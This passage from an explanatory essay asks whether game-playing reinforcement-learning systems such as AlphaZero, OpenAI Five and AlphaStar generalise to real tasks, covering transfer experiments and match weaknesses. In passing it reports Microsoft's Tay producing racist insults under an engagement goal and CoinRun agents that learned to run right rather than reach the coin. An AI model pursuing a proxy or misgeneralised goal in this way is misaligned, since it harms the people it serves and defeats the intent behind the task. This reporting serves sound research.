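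DeepMind's MuZero is the best reply to Bengio. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi while searching with a learned model instead of the exact rules. This shows that lookahead can work with a model that predicts only what matters for choosing a move. But MuZero learned that model from millions of practice games played under the real rules, so it still needed a simulator for training, though it relied on one less when choosing a move.

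A second way round the problem is to train on many randomly altered simulators, so that the real world is more likely to resemble one used in training. OpenAI did something similar when it varied the heroes' health and speed. This helps when engineers know roughly what can vary. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, describe cases where even a rough simulator is hard to build. Some systems, such as the cooling plant of a data centre or a soft object in a robot's grip, are too complex to model properly. Other tasks vary too much. A robot arm might have to assemble thousands of different objects, too many to model individually.

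These researchers worked at Google Brain and DeepMind, so the criticism came from insiders. They accepted that reinforcement learning could reach superhuman skill on tasks that people could simulate properly, and asked why it had spread so slowly elsewhere. They listed nine difficulties, which the last column of the table below compares with the four systems' games.

| Difficulty | Example outside games | In the four systems' games |
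|---|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records | Replacing an existing controller, with only its logs to learn from | AlphaGo and AlphaStar began with records but could then practise freely |
| Few attempts on the real system | Drug therapies, where a result may take months | Absent: practice was almost unlimited |
| Many continuous measurements and controls | The sensors and controls that cool a data centre | Partly present in the video games |
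| Safety limits | A robot's contact forces and battery level | Absent: a lost practice game did no harm |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Wear in a motor, or a user's state of mind | Present in the video games |
| Unclear or conflicting goals | Saving both time and energy | Absent |
| Operators who want explanations | Finding out why a controller failed | Absent |
| Decisions in real time | A website that must choose an advert within milliseconds | Present in matches but not in practice |
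| Delayed effects | Waiting weeks to learn whether a recommendation was good | Present, especially in the video games |

Dota 2 and StarCraft II had four of the nine difficulties, at least in part. Real time was one of them, but developers could still change the speed of the game. OpenAI ran its practice games at about half the normal speed, because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many games. Developers can't slow down a real robot's fall or speed up a building's response to its heating.

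A program that learns on a real machine has to behave acceptably while it is still learning, so it can't try many unusual actions. Its data then covers only a small range of situations and rarely includes the accidents it most needs to avoid, which makes safe behavior harder to learn. By contrast, AlphaZero could start with random moves and lose any number of games without causing harm.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues thought these difficulties could be overcome. Researchers had made progress on each, but little work addressed them all together. To encourage such work, the team modified a simulated humanoid task to include all nine, with limits on joint angles and foot forces, delayed controls, and friction and mass that changed between attempts. In a follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured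 how each difficulty affected leading algorithms and released a set of tasks with these difficulties. Simulation lets researchers isolate one difficulty at a time.

Their list of nine difficulties also supports the optimists a little. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that not every real system has all nine, though many have all of them to some degree. A recommendation system can't damage itself the way a robot can, and a building controller has minutes to make each decision. So "real tasks" is too broad a category for the second premise.

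### Tasks without a clear score

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that games are "a very, very unusual thing". He doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily, partly because every game has a goal that a program can calculate. A self-driving car needs a goal that covers arriving promptly, obeying the law and protecting human life under uncertainty, and someone has to decide how to weigh these aims.

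Domingos's example of a badly chosen goal was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay's goal was to engage people, and according to Domingos, the best way to do that turned out to be racist insults. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Tay was a different kind of system from the game-playing programs, so it illustrates the danger of a poor goal more than any limit of self-play.

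OpenAI Five had a mild form of the problem. A change to its network raised its win rate, but the improvement did not show up in its shaped reward. OpenAI noticed because it could also count wins. Outside games, there is often no second, reliable measure to reveal such mistakes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe how engineers train a system to improve one metric, then discover others they also need to protect. They add that an average can hide failures, which matters in a factory that needs a controller to work on every robot.

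IBM's Watson is the closest thing to a historical test of whether success at a game predicts success at work. It beat the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings in 2011 by interpreting clues and searching documents, which looked like clerical work. In 2017 the health publication Stat found that a descendant, Watson for Oncology, was struggling to design personalised cancer treatments. Bengio, who had collaborated with the Watson team, said that the quiz questions needed little common sense and that understanding a medical article was much harder. This case is a reason not to judge a task by its resemblance to a game, but it is only weak evidence about AlphaZero's methods because Watson did not learn by self-play.

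### Built-in structure and the range of tasks

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, approached the subject through an old debate about how much of the human mind is present at birth. His paper uses "AlphaStar" as a joint name for AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, not for DeepMind's later StarCraft II system.

Marcus wrote cognition as a function of four variables:

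cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have zero *r* and *k* and very little *a*, perhaps just a rule for adjusting a network after a reward, and would learn everything else from experience.

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus replied that it had innate algorithms (*a*), representational formats (*r*) and knowledge (*k*). He counted tree search under both *a* and *r*, and the board and the rules under *r*. He considered its use of the board's symmetries a mixture of algorithm and knowledge. The designers also decided which of these parts to keep for chess, where the symmetries do not hold.

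Marcus then compared these programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which was closer to a blank slate. It had no game rules, no special representation beyond the screen, the score and the joystick, no use of symmetries and no tree search. He assumed that it could not have played Go at the highest level, and inferred that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its extra structure. In his view, AlphaGo illustrated "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

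This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't rest on a controlled comparison. The Atari system and AlphaGo differed in many ways besides built-in structure, and Marcus only suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go. DeepMind's own ablations are better evidence, and they do show that search mattered.

Marcus went on to ask what the built-in parts were good for. People are not born with the rules of Go or the size of its board, and they can learn many games with the same equipment. He expected DeepMind's programs to fail at things that a human player finds easy:

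- playing on a board of a different size or shape without retraining
- playing to lose instead of to win
- answering simple questions about a position, such as whether it is symmetrical or which colour has more stones
- using their knowledge to teach
- learning the rules of an unfamiliar game
- using skill at one game to learn another faster

Researchers have since tested some of these predictions. He concluded that the success at Go, chess and shogi suggested the same machinery would probably handle other "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games", but might not handle other kinds of games, let alone thinking in general. He gave Diplomacy, which requires players to form alliances, and Charades, which requires acting and guessing what others have in mind, as games with very different demands.

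The strongest reply is that DeepMind removed human games, hand-made inputs and symmetries from one version to the next, and the programs played better. If built-in knowledge were the main source of their strength, removing it should have made them weaker. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, went much further in a debate with Marcus in October 2017. Marcus proposed ten things that an AI might need from the start, such as representations of objects and causes, and LeCun said that none of them had to be built in.

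Marcus's answer to the point about direction was that removing parts until a program only just works shows the least machinery that suffices for that kind of task, and gives little information about distant ones. Over the next two years, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar partly supported him. They dropped tree search, but their designers added memory, reward tables and human strategy summaries, so they did add new components for each new kind of game. However, he had also expected that handling both Atari and board games would take more built-in machinery than either did alone, and MuZero was evidence against this. In 2019 it handled both with one algorithm, and although it added a learned model, it no longer needed the rules of the game for its search.

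He acknowledged that his case for more innate structure in AI was weaker than his criticism of DeepMind's claims, because nobody had systematically searched for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many tasks.

Marcus's argument also gives less support to the skeptical reading than it first seems to. If people are born with a great deal of structure, as he believes, then built-in structure is no obstacle to general intelligence. AlphaZero's structure counts against it because it was so specific, with a 19-by-19 grid that is useful for Go rather than something like a notion of objects, which would be useful almost everywhere.

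### Skill bought with practice

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet, then at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, including board games and video games. He argued that skill depends heavily on a system's prior knowledge and practice, and that an experimenter can supply as much of both as the budget allows.

A lookup table for noughts and crosses is the simplest example. The game has only 5,478 possible positions, so a program can store the best move for each and never lose. Whoever worked out the moves supplied all the intelligence, and the table would not help with any other game, or even with a slightly larger board.

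Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how much the tasks differ from those it has already met. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same Elo rating at Go, one after 5 million games and the other after 50,000. By Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent, because it needed only a hundredth of the practice, though a conventional benchmark would rate the two equally. The four systems do badly by this standard, since each practised far more than any person could.

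A defender can point out that no program could master Go by storing every position, as the lookup table does for noughts and crosses. Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. AlphaGo Zero's longer run produced 29 million games, or about 4 billion positions, so almost every position it met in a serious match was new to it. Pieter Abbeel, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that a program facing so many possibilities has to generalise. Practice did teach AlphaGo Zero to generalise, but only from some Go positions to others, and Chollet's definition concerns unfamiliar tasks.

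A second reply is that if long training lets a system learn many new tasks quickly, the training time should be divided among those tasks. A system that had practised for 45,000 years and could then learn 10,000 new games in an hour each would have used about four and a half years per game. GPT-3 did something like this, since it could attempt many tasks after a few examples. The reply fails for the four game systems because their makers did not build them to learn further tasks quickly.

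People can also reject Chollet's definition if, for example, they want to know how AI will affect jobs or security, and so may care more about what a system can do than about how efficiently it learned. His definition suits the question about general intelligence better, because what he measures is close to the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks without long retraining.

Turning the definition into a test has been harder. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of abstract puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Skeptics raised the same doubt about Go, and it applies to any single family of tasks, but it does not weaken the underlying claim about practice.

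*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. This supports Chollet's view that scores alone leave out something important. But the finding comes from comparing cost with performance, so it is more about the cost of an answer than about how much experience a system needed to learn.

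### Turning other tasks into games

The second premise is the weakest, because engineers can sometimes supply a simulator and a score for a task that lacks them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, made this argument to Quanta Magazine in 2018. He expected cheaper specialised chips to give engineers a reason to pose more problems as games, and suggested that dialogue systems might train by talking to themselves.

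Protein folding was the article's best example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what it does. Chemists knew the rules roughly well enough to assess a particular shape, but, as in chess, there were far too many possibilities to try. Since 2008, hundreds of thousands of people had played *Foldit*, an online game that scores proposed structures. A program might train in a similar way by trying to beat its own best score. In 2018 this was a proposal without results, so it could weaken the premise but not refute it.

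*From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) argues that Go is hard in many of the same ways as self-driving cars, robotics, theorem proving and digital assistants, because all of them combine a vaguely specified problem with a huge number of possible solutions. The comparison works for judging a half-finished game, since nobody could write down what makes a Go position good. It works less well for the final result, which Go's rules settle exactly. Theorem proving has the same advantage, because a program can check a formal proof, but a digital assistant has no such check on whether it has understood what somebody wanted.

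The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with an AI researcher, calls AlphaGo the "cleanest worked example" of search, learning from experience and self-play, and recommends going back to it to understand how more general systems might learn. A skeptic could accept this description, since Go made a clean example because it left out so many complications.

The first premise is stronger if limited to the properties that mattered. The video games showed that self-play could work with partial observation and long games, but all four systems relied on large amounts of fast simulated practice and a reliable score. The argument remains strong for tasks where each attempt is slow, costly or dangerous, or where people disagree about what counts as success. Even for those tasks, it shows only that the game results were weak evidence that the methods would succeed, not that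 they would fail.

If this narrower argument is right, the methods should spread first to tasks where a computer can check the answer and easily repeat the attempt, such as mathematics and programming, and more slowly to robotics, medicine and negotiation.

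## Experiments on whether game skill transfers

Of the skeptics' four claims, the one about skill transfer is the easiest to test directly. A researcher trains an agent on one task, changes the task, and measures how much skill is left. If little is left, the researcher can let the agent practise the new task and compare it with an agent that started from scratch and had the same practice. Both measurements matter because an agent may fail at first and still learn the new task much faster than one starting from scratch.

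### What the four systems show

AlphaZero is weaker evidence on whether game skill transfers than people often assume. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, partly because a network built for one game would not have fitted another. The chess network had 4,672 outputs for moves, while a Go network needs 362, one for each point and one for passing. The algorithm clearly transferred between games, but DeepMind did not report any attempt to reuse parts of the chess network for shogi, so the results don't show whether the trained network could have helped.

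OpenAI Five carried skill from one task to another, although the tasks were versions of the same game. Each time the game or the network's design changed, OpenAI used a method called surgery to build a new network that made the same choices as the old one in every situation the old one could face. For example, if the team added an input, it could connect that input with weights of zero, so the input had no effect until training changed those weights. When an exact match was impossible, the team used an approximate one.

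Surgery allowed OpenAI to move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG, though Berner and colleagues also report many failed attempts. Surgery preserved the agent's skill through each change, but the agent ended up weaker than Rerun, which had trained from scratch. OpenAI had seen a similar problem when it added heroes late in training and the network was slow to master them. Existing skill was a good starting point, but it seems to have made the final improvements harder.

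### Small changes to a familiar game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent on this game until it played well (*Schema Networks*, 2017). They then raised the paddle slightly, or put an unbreakable barrier in front of the bricks. The agent's score collapsed, though a person would barely notice the raised paddle.

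Vicarious's own program kept most of its score. It learned cause-and-effect rules, such as that a ball destroys a brick it touches, and used them to plan. It also had the advantage of receiving a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, but giving the standard agent the same information did not close the gap.

An agent might score lower on an altered game because the game is harder, not because the agent learned the wrong thing. To avoid this problem, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made Atari games easier by overwriting parts of each game's memory while it ran. In their version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still, and in Pong the opponent's paddle stops moving once it has returned the ball.

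The Pong change hurt the agents because they had not learned to follow the ball. The opponent's paddle is programmed to track the ball's height, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching the paddle, but this method fails when the paddle stops moving.

The team compared six kinds of agent with ordinary people on 15 games, with one variation of each. The people practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes, then played the variation for 15 minutes. They improved sharply on 11 games and noticeably on 2, and did worse on 2. IMPALA, the most robust agent, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more. Agents that worked from lists of objects and used decision trees did better, losing less than 30% on 9 games.

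The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The researchers chose variations that most agents played badly and that they expected people to play well, so the results do not show how often agents fail when a game changes. The agents' networks were also frozen, while the people could learn during their 15 minutes on the variation. IMPALA had started so far above expert humans that it still outscored them on average in the altered games.

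These agents had also trained on 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at normal speed, in a game that never varied. OpenAI Five had far more practice, and OpenAI deliberately varied it. So the Atari results are evidence about what reinforcement learning produces from unvaried practice, not measurements of OpenAI Five.

### How much variety an agent needs

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Chiyuan Zhang, Oriol Vinyals and two colleagues, tested agents in simple mazes for overfitting, which means doing well on practised examples and badly on new ones. Some of the agents earned the best possible reward on their training mazes but performed very differently from one another on new ones. Adding randomness to the game, a common precaution, did not reliably prevent or reveal overfitting. Vinyals later led the AlphaStar project, so this was another criticism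 from inside the field.

OpenAI then measured how much variety in training was enough for skill to transfer. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program can generate unlimited levels. The team trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on levels they had never seen.

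Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted badly, and a gap between training and test performance remained even at 16,000. A person who had finished 100 levels of such a game would expect little trouble with the next one. Larger networks narrowed the gap, as did standard image-recognition techniques such as randomly altering the training images.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by the same group, extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In several games, agents trained on more levels also scored better on the training levels, which is surprising because they had more to learn. The variety seems to have forced them to learn skills that worked across levels.

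Even an agent that handles new levels well may have learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin elsewhere after training, and the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. They could still jump and avoid obstacles, but they had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made this mistake much rarer.

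Training on more varied tasks has since produced much more transfer. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2025) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks, in which an agent controls motors and thrusters to make one object touch another. An agent trained on these tasks could solve some human-designed tasks it had never seen. After practising on a new task, it did much better than an agent trained from scratch, and it solved some tasks that the other agent never learned.

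The gap between practised and unfamiliar levels shrinks as the practice becomes more varied, so it is not a fixed property of reinforcement learning. But the "unfamiliar" tasks in these experiments all come from the same generator as the familiar ones. A new CoinRun level has the same controls, kinds of obstacle and goal. A skeptic can reasonably say that the agent is still a narrow system with a slightly wider task.

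### What earlier practice is worth

OpenAI's Retro Contest, held in spring 2018, tested whether practice on some levels of a game helped an agent learn others faster. The game was Sonic the Hedgehog, a platform game with hand-designed levels. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), the paper OpenAI published with the contest, set aside 47 levels for training and 11 for testing. On each test level, the agent had a million steps of practice, about 18 hours of play.

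| Player | Average score on test levels |
|---|---|
| PPO, starting from nothing | about 1,490 |
| PPO, after practice on the training levels | about 3,130 |
| Rainbow, starting from nothing | about 2,750 |
| Rainbow, after practice on the training levels | about 2,970 |
| People | about 7,440 |

PPO is the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, and Rainbow is a descendant of DeepMind's Atari program. Earlier practice doubled PPO's score but barely changed Rainbow's, and both scored far below the human players, who had two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level. The contest winner scored about 4,690 out of a possible 10,000 or so on a different set of secret levels. The winning teams mostly tuned or extended existing algorithms.

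Espeholt and colleagues (2018) got a more encouraging result with IMPALA, DeepMind's system for training one agent on many machines. They trained a single agent on 30 tasks at once in a three-dimensional world, including mazes, memory tests and gathering objects. The best single agent reached about 49% of human performance on average, while separate agents, each trained on one task, reached about 45%. The tasks shared skills, such as moving and recognising objects, that the single agent could learn once and use in all of them.

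The gain did not extend to tasks with less in common. The team trained one agent on 57 Atari games, with as much practice on each game as separate agents had. Its median score was about 60% of human level, compared with about 190% for the separate agents. Atari games share little beyond a screen and a joystick, so the single network mostly had to learn 57 separate skills. Still, it was unusual for its time in playing all 57 games.

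People did far better than agents in all these tests, but they had prior knowledge to draw on. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and fetches a key to open a door. They then redrew it to hide one kind of clue at a time, keeping the rules and layout the same. In one version the ladders and enemies were plain coloured blocks. In others the background looked like objects, or identical things looked different.

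Removing these clues raised the time people needed to solve the game from about 2 minutes to over 20. A reinforcement-learning agent needed around 4 million actions to solve the original game, compared with about 3,000 for people. Hiding what the objects were made little difference to the agent, because it had no prior knowledge of what things like ladders were for.

The result shows why it is misleading to compare only how much people and agents practice. A person who learns a game in 2 minutes is using years of experience with objects, gravity and other games, and it is unfair to expect the same of an agent that has had none. But the result also supports the skeptics on transfer, the most important point here, because people can reuse what they have learned elsewhere and the agents in these studies mostly could not.

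### Other board sizes

Marcus predicted in 2018 that DeepMind's Go programs would need retraining to play on another board, pursue another goal, or use their skill in another game. Researchers have tested all three predictions on programs that learn the way AlphaZero does.

The prediction about board size was correct for AlphaZero itself, but the reason has little to do with understanding Go. Fujita (2024), in *AlphaViT*, explains that most of AlphaZero's network could handle any board because it applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere. Its last layers, however, have a separate weight for each point, so they only work with a fixed number of points. A 13-by-13 board leaves some of those weights with no input.

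KataGo, a Go program that reduced the compute needed for AlphaZero's method, can play on boards of different sizes. Its network summarises each pattern by its average and maximum over the whole board, which gives the same number of values whatever the board's size. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a run in which one network learned to play on boards from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19, with varying rules and varying points given to White for moving second. Between 37.5% and 50% of the practice games used the 19-by-19 board. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a paper on opponents trained to beat KataGo, reports that more recent training used boards from 7-by-7 to 19-by-19, with about 54% of games at full size.

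A better test of Marcus's point is to have the network play on a board size it has never seen. In a forum thread, *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, KataGo's developer reported that networks trained only up to 19-by-19 "seem to work okay" on larger boards. A 2020 release of KataGo allowed boards up to 29-by-29. According to its notes, the networks still seemed very strong, but their score estimates might be less accurate and they might misjudge whether very large groups of stones would live. They were likely to play better when the increase in size was smaller.

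According to *Extra Networks*, a list of specially trained networks on KataGo's website, the official networks start to "behave nonsensically" on boards more than 30 points wide. An enthusiast called Friday9i then trained one of them for months on large boards. The new network, published in May 2025, was hundreds of Elo points stronger than the official ones on boards with widths in the high 20s and almost always beat them on boards with widths in the 30s. In a forum post, *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*, Friday9i shared a 50-by-50 game that KataGo had played against itself and said that scoring errors remained, especially on boards larger than 40-by-40.

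Two other networks on the list show how skill can carry over to a new board size or be lost on an old one. One trained only on rectangular boards up to 15-by-15, including narrow ones such as 6-by-15. According to the page, it may still play at a very strong amateur level on a 19-by-19 board, which it never saw in training. The other began as an ordinary KataGo network and then trained for months on 9-by-9 positions alone. It became one of the strongest 9-by-9 players, but according to KataGo it will have forgotten how to judge other sizes, so its skill, like OpenAI Five's, depended on what it was still practising.

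Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) ran the most systematic test of these predictions in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, and cited Marcus as a reason for it. They trained small AlphaZero-style networks for 20 hours each on eight graphics processors, then moved each one to other boards and games without further training. Each transferred network played 300 games against a network trained for 20 hours on the new board or game. Both used tree search with the correct rules. A win rate of 50% would mean that the transferred network played as well as the one trained there.

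The table gives the results for Hex, in which players take turns placing stones and try to connect opposite sides of the board.

| Trained on | Win rate on 9×9 | On 11×11 | On 13×13 | On 19×19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 38% | 15% | 77% | 92% |
| 9×9 | – | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 11×11 | 30% | – | 100% | 100% |
| 13×13 | 1% | 0% | – | 100% |
| 19×19 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

The networks that moved to larger boards often beat the ones that had trained there. Some of this was remarkable transfer, but the opponents were also weak. Games on a large board last longer and each position takes more computation, so a network learns much less in 20 hours there than on a smaller board such as 9-by-9 Hex. A program can learn on a small board, where training takes less computation, and then play on a big one, as people who take up Go often do.

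Changing the shape of the board was much harder. In Breakthrough, where each player tries to get a piece to the far side, networks trained on square boards won at most 3% of games on hexagonal ones. But one network trained on a small hexagonal board, which at first won no games on the ordinary 8-by-8 square board, practised there for 20 hours and then won 95% of games against a network that had trained there from scratch for the same time. Testing it only before this practice would have suggested that nothing had transferred.

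### A different goal

Marcus's clearest example of a different goal was playing to lose, and his prediction that skill would not transfer held in Hex. In misère Hex, the player who connects their two sides loses. When Soemers and colleagues transferred a network from ordinary Hex to misère Hex, it won 0% of its games, and a network transferred the other way also won 0%. The search used the new rules, but at 800 simulations a move it could not make up for a network that rated the wrong positions highly. A person who knows Hex would understand the new aim at once, even if they played it badly.

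The result is different when the new goal is closer to the old one. KataGo tries mainly to win but also, to a lesser degree, to win by more points or lose by fewer. For each possible end of the game, its search adds up

±1 + *c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *b*)

where the first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *x* is the final margin in points, *x*₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search, *b* is the width of the board and *c* sets how much the margin matters. Take *c* = 0.4 on a 19-by-19 board in an even position, with *x*₀ = 0. Winning by one point is then worth about 1.01, winning by 19 points is worth 1.2, and losing by one point is worth about −1.01. So a narrow win is always better than a narrow loss, but the program still cares about the margin.

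The extra aim matters in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with several stones on the board. A program that aims only to win rates nearly all its moves there as equally hopeless, so it has little basis for choosing a good one. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* says that KataGo finds strong moves from such positions, and that other programs trained in AlphaZero's way do not do this well. KataGo did not adapt to a new goal by itself, because Wu had trained it to predict the score. But once the network predicts both the score and the winner, its search can put more or less weight on either.

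Larger changes of goal have needed more training. In kill-all Go, Black starts with 17 to 20 stones and tries to stop White from making any living group. A developer known as hzyhhzy adapted a KataGo network to this game in 2024 by modifying the code and training the network further. Marcus also doubted that such programs could use their knowledge to teach. KataGo's developers have since trained a separate network to predict what players of a given rank would do, using human games because self-play doesn't show how learners play. They suggest that teaching tools could use this network to pick out the mistakes a learner could realistically have avoided.

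### From one game to another

Moving a network from one game to another requires matching up their pieces and moves. Soemers and colleagues did this with Ludii, a system that describes hundreds of board games in one language. If both games had an input for "my pieces" or "the last move", they copied the old network's weights for that input into the new network. If a type of piece existed only in the new game, they matched it to the old piece with the most similar rules.

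Most of the networks won close to 0% of their games at a new game before practicing it. The exceptions were between closely related games. A network trained on Minishogi, a 5-by-5 version of shogi, won 97% of its games at full shogi against a network that had trained on shogi for the same 20 hours. As with Hex, the opponent had probably learned little in that time, since shogi is a much larger game. Several networks trained on other games about making lines of stones also won over 30% of their games at Connect6.

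After 20 hours of practice on the new game, earlier experience generally helped among the line-making games and never did serious harm. Among versions of Hex, however, it could do lasting harm. Networks that had first learned Diagonal Hex, in which only diagonal links between cells count, often still lost most of their games at ordinary Hex, and would have done better starting from scratch. In a longer study, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2023) used a version of Ludii with over 1,000 games and again found some cases of very successful transfer without practice. They argued that Atari and Procgen are poor tests of generality because their games vary so little in the actions a player can take.

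A network can also learn several games by training on them all from the beginning. Fujita replaced AlphaZero's network with a transformer, which cuts the board into patches and can take any number of them. A single network, with an extra input indicating the game, learned Connect 4, Gomoku and Othello together. It played them about as well as networks trained on one game, and sometimes better. It came close to AlphaZero's method on each game but did not surpass it. Training first on small boards also sped up learning on larger ones, especially in Gomoku.

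These results weaken Marcus's prediction about transfer between games but don't overturn it. A network can reuse skill when the new game resembles the old one, or when it has practised both, but a person still has to supply the rules each time. The experiments were also much smaller than those behind the four systems. Most of Soemers and colleagues' networks had around 200,000 parameters, compared with 159 million in OpenAI Five, and trained for less than a day. The results show how AlphaZero's method performs with little compute, but not whether a full-strength chess network would have given DeepMind a head start on shogi.

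## What matches and public play showed about weaknesses

Researchers study transfer by deliberately changing the task. An opponent can do something similar in a match by steering the game into positions that were rare in the program's training. Games against people are therefore also evidence of how well a program's skill generalizes.

One loss proves that a system has a weakness, but a few games can't show how common that weakness is. A weakness matters more if opponents can find it and exploit it repeatedly, and most of the famous matches gave people little chance to do that.

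| Games | Program's result | Opponents' chance to find and reuse a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | Five games in a week |
| OpenAI Five at The International, August 2018 | 0–2 | One game for each of two teams |
| AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa, December 2018 | 10–0 | A different agent in every game |
| AlphaStar against MaNa, January 2019 | 0–1 | One game |
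| OpenAI Five against OG, April 2019 | 2–0 | Two games on one day |
| OpenAI Five against the public, April 2019 | 7,215–42 | Repeated games, but for only four days |
| AlphaStar on the public server, 2019 | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Opponents did not know whom they were playing |

### Lee Sedol's fourth game

Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported that Lee beat AlphaGo in the fourth game on 13 March 2016, after losing the first three and with them the match. His 78th move wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000. Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79, but that its estimated chance of winning had stayed near 70% until about move 87, when it fell sharply.

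The rule that steers the search helps explain why AlphaGo was unprepared. Suppose the search has visited a position 10,000 times, *c* is 1, and the policy network gives a move a probability of 0.0001. Before the search tries that move, its bonus is 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01, so the search spends almost no time on it unless the alternatives look bad. But this doesn't explain the next eight moves, when Lee's stone was already on the board and AlphaGo's evaluation of the position was also wrong.

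AlphaGo lost one game in five, which is compatible with a true loss rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 72%, so the match could not show how often it would fail in this way. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against professionals and then beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. Based on match results in 2017, the weakness appeared to be gone.

### OpenAI Five in matches and in public

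At The International in August 2018, OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, a Brazilian professional team, and then to a team of well-known Chinese players. Berner and colleagues report that earlier versions of the system preferred big group fights to gathering resources for later. These versions could win within 20 minutes if they took an early lead, but if they fell behind they could not recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Both games at The International were long defeats of this kind.

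The losses are hard to use as evidence because OpenAI had changed the task only days earlier. On 18 August it replaced a simplified setup of several couriers with a single courier, and removed some inputs listed in its own log as "cheating" observations. On 26 August, after the losses, it doubled the size of the network's memory. OpenAI credited the improvement by the following April mainly to eight times as much training compute, so these weaknesses were at least partly those of an unfinished system.

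The 2–0 win over OG in April 2019 is also modest evidence by itself, since an evenly matched team would win both games a quarter of the time. OG had only two games to adjust to an unfamiliar style, in which heroes moved around the map far more than human players' heroes do and spent their resources sooner. The match did show that the system could now recover from a setback. In the first game OpenAI Five lost three heroes in close succession and its estimated chance of winning fell, but it went on to win.

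In the public games from 18 to 21 April, OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate came from 7,215 wins in 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. But people abandoned 3,140 of those games, some as soon as the two sides had picked their heroes. OpenAI counted these as wins, because its own program never gave up. Without them the win rate is

(7,215 − 3,140) / (7,257 − 3,140) = 4,075 / 4,117 ≈ 99.0%

The loss rate rises from about one game in 173 to one in 98 when abandoned games are excluded. The fair figure probably lies between the two. Most players who left were presumably losing, though Berner and colleagues note that a few probably had technical or personal reasons.

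Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 wins against OpenAI Five, so 13 wins came from teams that had already won at least once. If every team had a one in 173 chance of winning each game, those 29 teams would have needed about 2,250 more games to collect 13 more wins, which is nearly a third of all the games played. The average team played only 2.3 games, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Some teams were much stronger than the rest or had found a strategy that worked, and the published totals don't show which.

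Repeated wins matter because an average win rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a program plays a thousand opponents once each and loses only to one, who has found a strategy that always beats it. The program wins 99.9% of its games, but once the strategy becomes public, the same program may lose nearly every game. OpenAI Five's public play lasted four days, so any such strategy had little time to spread.

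### The dispute over AlphaStar's speed

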